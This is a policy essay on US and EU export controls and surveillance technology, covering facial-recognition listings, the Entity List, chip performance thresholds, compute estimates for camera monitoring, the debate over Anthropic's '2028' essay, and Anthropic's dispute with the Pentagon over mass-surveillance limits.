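The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment* says the entry covers systems that match unknown prints against a large database, but not door locks, laptop readers or attendance systems, which check a claimed identity or search a small known group. A general-purpose scanner is not covered, even if its maker advertises it for fingerprinting, unless someone has modified or configured it for that job. For sensors that could go into a laptop, a door lock or a police system, the guidance recommends asking BIS for an official classification.

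### The 2024 proposal on facial recognition

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed adding "facial recognition systems" to entry 3A981. It also proposed adding software to entry 3D980 if it was "specially designed" to recognise people by analysing and matching their faces, voices or fingerprints. The agency's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Restrictions on U.S. Persons' Support for Foreign Military* (2024), said the target was technology that can enable mass surveillance.

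Exporters would have needed a licence to sell to most of the world. National Law Review's *Footnote Frenzy* (2024) lists 38 exempt countries, including India, Turkey and most of Europe, Hungary among them. The same product would have needed a licence for sale to police in Uganda or Serbia, but not in Turkey. BIS expected fewer than 200 licence applications from the whole proposal, which also included controls on sales to foreign police.

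The draft exempts two kinds of software. The first only detects people or objects, for example to count shoppers or draw a box around each pedestrian. The second only confirms who someone is so that they can use a personal device or enter a building. Companies had told BIS that carmakers were developing face recognition for keyless entry, and few people would want those cars to need export licenses.

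The second exemption is hard to defend on technical grounds, because the same network can verify one person or search for thousands. A developer who buys software that compares an employee's face with one stored photograph can write a short program that repeats the comparison for 10,000 photographs. The exemption is reasonable for a phone that keeps its matcher locked inside the device, but much harder to justify for a software library that a customer can build into any product.

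Bureau of Industry and Security officials seem to have seen part of the problem when they wrote that there was no longer any effective difference between systems that need a person's active permission and systems that can work secretly. The National Law Review article describes another awkward case, an airport screen that scans a passenger's face to show the right gate but stores the picture in a database open to police, which may help them follow the passenger.

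The proposal is also inconsistent about its target. Its introduction describes systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the draft entry covers "facial recognition systems" without that limit. A tool that helps a detective search old mugshots would fit the entry but not the introduction's description. BIS would have to settle which scope it meant in a final rule.

Ten organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, supported the proposal in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Civil society joint comments to BIS* (2024) but wanted it to go further. They asked for controls on technology that tracks people by their eyes, gait, voice or personal appearance, according to Biometric Update's *Human rights groups want tighter US export controls for facial recognition*. "Personal appearance" could include a search for a woman in a red hat, which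 the proposal would not cover.

Businesses had preferred controls on particular uses and buyers to new entries on the list. In 2020 BIS asked for comments on possible surveillance controls and received 22. Eleven expressed this preference, on the grounds that the technology is widely available and that a written description soon goes out of date. The second argument is stronger now, because the draft does not mention vision-language models, which can now compare faces.

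BIS has not finalised the proposal, and the eCFR text of August 2026 still leaves facial recognition out of entry 3A981. The agency does not appear to have withdrawn the proposal, but probably does not treat it as a priority. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes plans for rules on chips and drones but mentions none on facial recognition.

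### Is a general model "specially designed" to match faces?

US export regulations treat software as "specially designed" for a function if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for performing that function. The definition excludes software that developers made for general purposes, without a particular controlled product in mind.

A dedicated face matcher would almost certainly fall under the entry, because it is trained only to tell people apart. A version of CLIP fine-tuned to match faces should also be covered, although the original CLIP would not be. A general vision-language model such as Gemma4-31B would probably fall outside the entry. It can compare faces, but its developers trained it to describe and answer questions about all kinds of pictures. The fingerprint guidance treats general-purpose scanners in much the same way.

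Software that searches video from a typed description would avoid export controls even more easily, because it does not analyse or match facial features when it looks for, say, a red hat.

The proposal controls finished systems more strictly than the models inside them. The words "specially designed" apply to software in entry 3D980, and to components and accessories in entry 3A981, but not to facial recognition systems themselves. A company that built a watchlist product around Gemma would therefore need a licence to export it. A foreign police force could avoid the requirement by downloading the model and building the product at home, since US export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download.

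The United States briefly had a control on large general-purpose models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091 for the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS never enforced the rule, and it formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal changed very little for surveillance, because the entry's threshold, the same as in California's law, would have excluded the face matcher and DeepSeek-R1 even if the entry had covered models that anyone can download.

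### The European test of covert surveillance

Regulation 2021/821, the EU's main export law for products with both civilian and military uses, lists several surveillance tools, such as equipment that intercepts phone calls and software for breaking into devices, but not facial recognition. Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which are items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

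An exporter needs permission if the authorities warn that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters who learn of such a plan themselves must notify the authorities, who then decide whether the sale needs permission.

The European Commission explained the test in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2659* (2024), and member governments approved the text as the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024). The guidelines say Article 5 does not automatically cover facial recognition, because it has many other uses. It may be covered if it can monitor or analyse stored video and its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. The guidelines interpret "specially designed" to mean that covert surveillance must be the product's main purpose, but not necessarily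 its only one.

Ordinary cameras, even high-resolution ones filming a public square, are outside the definition because they do not take data from an information system. A system of cameras and AI could still qualify as a whole, so an exporter that ships the cameras and the analysis software under separate contracts would have to consider what the buyer is putting together.

It is less clear when a camera in plain sight counts as covert surveillance. Under the Council of the European Union's text, surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone diverts the data to a purpose that people were not told about. A city that puts up signs saying its cameras manage traffic, then uses the footage to find people who attended a protest, would fit that description well. A police watchlist disclosed by accurate signs at every entrance would fit it less well, although it might do more harm.

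The European test could cover software that searches video from typed descriptions more easily than the American proposal. It does not require the software to identify anyone or analyze faces, so a tool that police secretly use to search stored footage for a red hat might qualify. A general vision-language model would not qualify, because covert surveillance is not its main purpose. An ethnicity detector made for a foreign police force has a fair chance of qualifying, which would partly close the gap the AI Act leaves.

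Whether a sale is controlled depends largely on what the seller knows. The guidelines require positive knowledge of the planned misuse, and say the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. But exporters have to look for warning signs, such as advertising that mentions covert surveillance, earlier misuse of a similar product, or a buyer with close ties to a repressive government. For a company selling to police in Kampala, the Ugandan police's statement that cameras helped them find suspects after the November 2020 protests ought to be a warning sign. The company could still say it had no evidence that this particular sale was meant for repression.

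### Controls on named buyers

End-user controls avoid most of these arguments about design. The United States puts foreign organisations that it considers a threat to its security or foreign policy on the Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with goods or software covered by US export rules needs a licence, even for products that would not normally require one.

In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police and public security bodies. The other eight were companies:

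- Hikvision and Dahua, which make cameras
- SenseTime, Megvii and YITU, which specialise in facial recognition
- iFlyTek, the voice-recognition company
- Xiamen Meiya Pico, which makes tools for extracting data from phones
- Yixin Science and Technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses licences for these organisations, with a few exceptions. The restriction covers chips, database programs and spare parts alike, whether the product contains a narrow model, a general-purpose one or no AI at all. In 2020 BIS added more surveillance companies to the list, including the face-matching company CloudWalk. BIS says it had listed 103 organisations on human rights grounds by July 2024.

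The list kept growing for other reasons too. Miller & Chevalier count 143 additions in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026.

For some buyers, the controls extend to goods made outside the United States with American technology. Huawei is the best-known of these buyers. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and automotive software without licences. The subsidiaries made the products in Germany using American equipment and components. Bosch had reported the violations itself, and BIS said the company's small compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with the rule.

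Organisations can get around a list of names by using other names. Miller & Chevalier describe how Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design software, sold to an alias of a listed Chinese military university. Cadence, which had ignored warning signs, pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures. A subsidiary with its own name and a legitimate business is harder to deal with than an alias, because BIS traditionally applied the restrictions only to the organisations it had named.

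### The affiliates rule and its second suspension

BIS tried to solve the subsidiary problem in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which would extend the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations directly or indirectly own 50% or more. Stakes held by different listed owners count together. If Hikvision owned 30% of a software company and Dahua owned 25%, their combined 55% would bring the company under the rule.

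The rule was in force for less than two months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it in November 2025 because of trade talks with China. It was due to return on 10 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published the day before, keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027.

The notice gives no reason for the extension, but China made a matching concession. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry announced on 9 November that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, and linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks. The future of a rule that would tighten controls on surveillance companies therefore seems to depend on a trade bargain.

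In the meantime, an unlisted subsidiary can often buy what its listed parent cannot, unless the seller has reason to think the parent will receive it. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese surveillance companies under American restrictions had obtained restricted chips through subsidiaries or rented computing power from other companies.

### Treating all police as restricted buyers

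The July 2024 proposal included a broader end-user control that would not depend on naming specific organisations. It defined "foreign-security end users" as organisations with the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force. The definition covered everything from national ministries to town police, as well as private contractors, prisons, labour camps and data centres that do the same work. It excluded fire, ambulance and rescue services.

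Under the proposal, exporters would have needed a licence to supply anything on the Commerce Control List to these organisations in countries that are under a US arms embargo or that the United States treats as sponsors of terrorism. This requirement would have been broad, because the list includes ordinary electronics. In the eCFR, entry 3A991 covers 32-bit processors capable of 5 billion operations a second, which exporters can sell to most destinations without a licence. The proposal would have required a licence to sell a computer with such a processor to a police station in Xinjiang.

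This would have been the best of the American proposals for reaching general-purpose technology, because a licensing officer could ask who was buying a server without having to interpret "specially designed". But its geographical limits were a serious weakness. Uganda, unlike China and Myanmar, is not under a US arms embargo. The rights groups also complained that the list of countries omitted Kyrgyzstan, even though it had signed a data-sharing agreement with Russia.

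The proposal would also have restricted what Americans do, even when no American product was involved. For example, an American engineer might have needed a licence to maintain Chinese cameras for a foreign police force. But this would have applied only to police forces that BIS had individually marked on the Entity List. BIS does not appear to have adopted any of these police controls.

### How the chip limits work

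The United States also controls advanced chips, mainly to stop China from training frontier AI models. The rules give each chip a score called total processing performance. Its formula is:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

- $M$ is the number of multiply-and-add calculations the chip can perform each second, in trillions.
- The 2 is there because chip makers count each multiply-and-add as two operations.
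- $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip usually performs fewer calculations a second on longer numbers.

If the chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest score counts. An A100, for example, can perform 156 trillion multiply-and-add calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800.

A data-centre chip that scores less than 4,800 can still need a licence. Under the eCFR version of the rules, a score of 1,600 is enough if the chip's "performance density", which is its score divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Lighter controls apply at somewhat lower densities. Without the density test, a buyer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by joining many small, efficient chips that each scored below it.

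The speeds for the first two chips in this table are only illustrations, but they are plausible for equipment of that kind.

| Chip | Speed | Score | Above a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inside an AI camera | 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 32 | No |
| Chip in a small local server | 130 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 1,040 | No |
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second | 4,992 | Yes |
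| NVIDIA H100 | About 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second | About 15,800 | Yes |

The camera chip would have to be 150 times as fast to reach the main limit. The lower limits don't apply to it, because the rules exempt chips that score below 4,800 and aren't designed or marketed for data centres. The rules expressly include vision processors, so a camera chip would need a licence if it were fast enough.

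Camera chips are slow partly because a typical network camera gets less than 30 watts through its cable, while an A100 can draw 400. A small chip is also enough, because the camera only has to analyse its own pictures with a trained model. Hikvision already buys its camera chips from a Chinese supplier, so the American limits would matter little to its cameras even if they were much lower.

Chips under the limits can also train narrow models. A gaming card that scores just under 4,800 is nearly as fast as an A100, so it too could train the face matcher in about a week.

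BIS has several times changed who can buy the faster chips. In January 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, it stopped refusing licences by default for some advanced chips and began to consider applications case by case from exporters that meet conditions on security, testing and production. The change could help a Chinese company that wants to train a large vision-language model, but a maker of face matchers hardly needs it.

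In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on renting computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to an overseas data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, though US-based companies can be exempt.

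Morrison Foerster put the threshold for renting at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres. The rule could stop a Chinese surveillance company from renting enough chips abroad to train a frontier model, but not from renting a few dozen to adapt an existing one. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 on 200,000 police documents takes about as much arithmetic as one H100 can do in three days at a third of full speed.

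These limits closely follow the logic of the frontier AI laws. They reach general-purpose AI at the largest scale, but they miss face matchers, camera chips and most small language models, including those the police adapt themselves. They could still weaken surveillance indirectly by slowing China's frontier developers.

### What the controls have changed so far

The most detailed evidence on American suppliers comes from a September 2025 Associated Press investigation, *Silicon Valley enabled brutal mass detention and surveillance in China, internal documents show*. Its reporters used leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, along with corporate documents and thousands of procurement records. They found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over several decades. In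 2009, for example, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor to design a national policing system.

Much of this trade was in general-purpose computing, such as servers, storage and software for analysing records. Neither controls on fingerprint systems nor the 2024 proposal to list facial recognition would have covered it. The companies generally said they had followed export law. They may well have, but that would also be a reason to criticise the law. The proposed control on sales to police would have covered many of these products, at least those on the Commerce Control List.

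The Associated Press also found that the flow of American technology slowed considerably after 2019, following sanctions and public anger over Xinjiang. This is reasonable evidence that the Entity List changed what American companies sold, although the investigation can't separate the list's effect from the effect of damage to the companies' reputations. By then, Chinese companies had built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it.

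The listed companies' results are mixed. Hikvision's revenue rose 60%, from about 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. SenseTime's revenue fell from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023. BIS listed both companies on the same day, so something other than the listing must explain much of the difference. Hikvision sells a wide range of equipment, while SenseTime depended more on software for Chinese cities, whose budgets were under pressure. Hikvision might also have grown faster without the restrictions, since losing suppliers can raise a company's costs without stopping its sales.

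Supply restrictions do not seem to have held back face matching. SenseTime, CloudWalk and Megvii had all been on the Entity List for more than two years when they led or shared the lead in some of NIST's rankings. This is unsurprising because face matching needs so little compute, and the companies also had years to buy chips before the restrictions began.

A country's licence requirement also cannot cover trade that the country has no part in. Judging by the deals Beraja and colleagues counted, an American item control on facial recognition would have directly covered fewer than one in ten surveillance AI purchases by the average autocracy or weak democracy. Co-operation with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Israel would cover more, but the 2024 proposal was for the United States alone.

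Western governments can restrict only the foreign parts and software inside Chinese surveillance products. Dahua, Huawei and Hikvision had all been on the Entity List for more than a year when Myanmar's generals planned new safe-city projects with the companies' technology. The list could stop an American company from supplying them with a chip, but it gave Washington no power over what they sold to Myanmar. Only China, as the exporter, or the buying country can require permission for such a sale.

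## Would limits on frontier computing power weaken surveillance states?

Chip limits that don't stop face-matching software could still hamper surveillance if they kept Chinese companies from building and running the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) argues for tighter limits partly for this reason. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it competes with the Chinese developers that the limits slow.

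### The human-enforcer argument

The essay's reasoning about repression comes down to four steps:

1. Authoritarian governments have needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and this has limited how far they could go.
2. Powerful AI may be able to do that work instead.
3. Building and running powerful AI takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which China can't yet make for itself.
4. So keeping those chips from China limits how far its government can automate repression.

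Step 1 is well founded. Enforcers cost money, and they can be slow, lenient or disloyal. The authorities in Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials to watch residents, one for every 125 people. The same ratio across China would take about 11 million officials.

For Step 2, the essay again cites Xinjiang, where it says facial recognition, biometric data collection and communications surveillance enabled repression on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. It predicts that frontier AI will make these capabilities cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated.

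None of the three needed a frontier model. The technology also didn't replace the enforcers, because its alerts sent officials to question people and record their answers. Xinjiang is therefore good evidence for Step 1 but very little evidence for Step 2. At most, it suggests that a language model could help by reading those answers and deciding which look suspicious. Anthropic could have found better support in Chinese online censorship, where companies already use general-purpose models for work human reviewers used to do.

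Even a very capable model can't drive someone to a detention camp or guard the gate. If a government doubts that its police will make arrests, software that chooses whom to arrest won't help much. AI seems likely to reduce the labour a government needs for surveillance well before it reduces the government's reliance on loyal people to use force.

### Ding's reply

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes seven of the essay's assumptions in his newsletter, ChinAI. The most important one here is that a government could put some new military capabilities into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

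Ding thinks AI will also run into organisational problems. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the environment AI agents worked in. Such adjustments would be far harder for an army or a national economy. Ding also argues that China is worse than the United States at spreading technology. For example, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

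The case for chip controls is weaker if AI takes ten years or more to change national power, because China then has time to develop its own advanced chips, and the controls may encourage it to do so. Anthropic replies that there is little evidence of Chinese chips catching up, despite years of state investment that began before the controls.

Language models do seem to have spread faster than electricity. Within about two months of DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, Chinese city officials, prosecutors and prison managers were using DeepSeek's models. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and by March 2026 SecurityWeek described Claude as deeply embedded in classified military systems, including some used in the Iran war. One of Ding's readers complained that the reply hardly considers that AI could improve massively in a short time,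 and AI's progress since then supports that complaint.

But installing a model is much easier than reorganising a police force around it, and the announcements from Chinese cities show little about how much police work has changed. Police may still adapt more quickly than Ding's history suggests. A factory that switched from steam to electric motors had to rearrange the whole building, whereas police already have the databases, and much of their work is reading reports.

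Chip controls are not a strong defence against surveillance, whether police adopt new AI models quickly or slowly. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls and a crackdown on copying American models would give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If police take many years to adopt a new model, that delay barely changes what they can do by the end of the decade. If they adopt it at once, the delay protects people for only a year or two.

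Ding also rejects the essay's choice between a future led by America and one led by an authoritarian China. Companies already mix technology from both countries. For example, Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Ding thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. That objection is strong for countries that would only buy Chinese products, but weaker for China itself, which is already authoritarian.

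### What it costs to watch a million cameras

Step 3 is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Suppose a police force wants a vision-language model to look at pictures from all its cameras, day and night. The computing it needs is:

$$R = C \times f \times T \times 2P, \qquad N = \frac{R}{s \times u}$$

- $R$ is the number of operations needed each second, and $N$ is the number of chips that can supply them.
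- $C$ is the number of cameras, and $f$ is the number of frames the model examines from each camera per second.
- $T$ is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which the model divides its input, for each frame.
- $P$ is the number of parameters in the model. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.
- $s$ is the chip's top speed, and $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice.

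With a million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 250 tokens a frame and a 7-billion-parameter model:

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 250 × 2 × 7 billion = 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At 40% of an H100's top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, the job takes roughly 900 of them.

The model size comes from Qwen2-VL-7B. The number of tokens, the frame rate and the 40% are assumptions. In Qwen2-VL, one token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so 250 tokens make a picture about 440 pixels on each side. That resolution is enough to detect a crowd or a fight but often too coarse to make out a distant face. The estimate covers only processing the pictures. Generating a description of each one would take more chips, because a model generates one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

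Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Version, for a million cameras | Operations a second | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one frame every ten seconds | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 900 |
| The same, but one frame a minute | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ | 150 |
| The same, but one frame a second | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8,800 |
| The same, but full high-definition frames of 2,600 tokens | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9,200 |
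| 2 billion parameters, one frame every ten seconds | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 250 |
| 70 billion parameters, one frame every ten seconds | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8,800 |
| 70 billion parameters, one frame a second | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 88,000 |
| CLIP-style embeddings for typed search, one frame every ten seconds | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 45 |

At $30,000 per H100, the chips in the first row would cost about $27 million, or $27 per camera. Zhangjiang, the Shanghai town with the "AI Middle Platform", would need about two chips for its 2,300 video sources.

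Human watchers would cost far more. If one guard can follow 20 screens and staffing a post around the clock takes five guards, a million cameras need 250,000 people. This comparison is the best support for Step 2, and it doesn't depend on evidence from Xinjiang. But it weakens Step 3, because a small free model and 900 chips are far from the frontier.

Officials' work in Xinjiang was closer to reading than to watching screens. If DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, read 10,000 tokens (around 7,500 English words) of new records about every resident every day, it would need about 540 H100s for Xinjiang's 25 million people and about 30,000 for all of China, at the same 40% utilization. These figures again leave out the model's written reasoning, which could multiply the computing required several times.

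A small model would also make many mistakes. A million cameras sending a frame every ten seconds produce 8.6 billion frames a day. If the model wrongly raised an alarm for one frame in 100,000, police would receive 86,000 false alarms a day. A better model might cut that number sharply, which gives police a reason to want one. But they could use a small model to check every frame and a large one to check only the alarms, which would add little to the number of chips they need.

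### How many chips China has

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Comparing these percentages with the estimate requires another assumption, about NVIDIA's total output. If NVIDIA produced the equivalent of 5 million H100s in 2026, which is probably too low, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about 200,000.

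A million cameras at the basic setting would then take less than half a percent of Huawei's output for the year. The 20 million cameras planned for Skynet would take about 9%. Half a billion cameras, roughly one for every three people in China, would need around 440,000 H100s, or more than two years of Huawei's entire output. At one frame a second, those cameras would need ten times as many chips.

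A shortage of chips could therefore limit how closely China watches everyone at once, but it would hardly affect surveillance of a single city or province. China could get around part of the national limit, because it also has chips from earlier years, smuggled chips and some that it bought legally, and its government can put the police ahead of other customers. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That ratio is a good predictor of who will train the best models, but not of whether Chinese police will run short of computing power.

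The police also don't need data-centre chips. At the basic setting, one camera needs about 350 billion operations a second. The mid-range example from the discussion of chip limits was a small local server rated at 130 trillion operations a second. Running at 40% of its top speed, it could handle about 150 cameras, provided it had enough memory to hold the model. A million cameras would need around 6,700 such servers, whose chips score far below the American limits.

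### Smaller models and lower limits

The number of chips needed will probably fall as models improve. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and other skills for more than 5,000 freely available language models. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. A similar improvement in vision-language models would reduce the 900 chips to 90.

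That forecast would be generous, because the best model on the list averaged only 52%, and Puri acknowledges that developers may tune their models to do well on such tests without making them much more useful. But the trend makes it harder for chip controls to hold back a police force that needs only adequate performance. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the same point about AI generally, and adds that smuggling is widespread. Anthropic answers that finding more efficient methods takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage slows this research too. That is plausible for a company trying to reach the frontier, but a police contractor can download an efficient model that somebody else has published.

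Puri also estimated how much computing power criminals would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based each estimate on a real case, such as the automated Twitter campaign around the Brexit vote, and used simulations to vary details such as model size and image resolution. Ten V100s, older NVIDIA chips outside the export limits, would provide more computing power than even the upper estimate for any of the campaigns.

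Lowering the limits enough to catch such uses would block ordinary work first. Puri measured the computing power needed for ordinary jobs, including call-centre transcription, spam detection and protein structure prediction, and found that each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns.

None of Puri's campaigns involved surveillance, and Puri concedes that mass surveillance, unlike those campaigns, does become more severe with scale. Compute limits should therefore help against it. The camera estimates support this, but mainly for a government that wants a large model to analyze footage from every camera in the country every second.

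*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, partly because broader controls could invade people's privacy and concentrate power. It would exclude consumer-scale computing and chips unrelated to AI, and focus on advanced data-centre chips, the largest data centres and record-breaking training runs. To detect a face-matching system, a government would have to monitor so much ordinary computing that the monitoring would itself be a form of mass surveillance.

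They allow that governments might have other reasons to control other specialised hardware. A licence for police camera systems would fit that exception because it would depend on what the equipment does. Chatham House's alternative is to combine compute thresholds with checks on cloud customers and limits on the questions people can put to a model. Those extra measures could work for a model that its developer hosts, but they would not affect a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on a computer in a police station.

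### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The argument for chip controls treats China as the danger and democracies as the safeguard. In early 2026 Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the U.S. government over mass surveillance. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Defense Department on terms that forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic could neither see what the department asked Claude to do nor stop it by technical means.

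In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

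Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but Anthropic thought a powerful general-purpose model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people. Amodei told CBS News that such analysis is legal but "was just never useful before the era of AI".

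That last claim is too strong. Government agencies were buying this kind of data before they had language models, so they must have found it useful. A general-purpose model could still help a lot, because commercial data is messy and much of it has no name or shared ID number, so an analyst has to work out which records belong together and what they mean. By the same arithmetic as before, DeepSeek-R1 running on about 7,400 H100s could read 10,000 tokens a day about each of roughly 340 million Americans, and the US government could easily afford that many chips.

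The department mainly argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. It did not publicly argue that Claude would improve domestic surveillance. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and noted that this was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told reporters that the country already had "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that had gone through the democratic process (Breaking Defense, 2026).

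The two sides meant different things by mass surveillance. The department meant something the law already forbids, while Anthropic also meant the analysis of bought data, which the law mostly allows. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Michael pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. If so, officials saw some value in applying a general-purpose model to such data. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) supports Anthropic's reading of the law, finding few limits on what the government may do with AI. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), warned the appeals court about the danger of using AI on the data that the department and other agencies collect.

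The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August the California court ruled that the ban and the supply-chain designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority thought that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

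On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely. Both lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither will settle whether an agency may use AI to analyse data it has bought about millions of people.

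The dispute complicates the claim that an American lead in AI protects people from surveillance, because the United States had the chips and the models and its government still wanted fewer restrictions on their use. Americans do have protections that people in Xinjiang lack. A company could refuse in public, newspapers could report the negotiations, and a judge could rule against the president. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one of them agrees to analyse the data, only Congress or the courts can stop the analysis.
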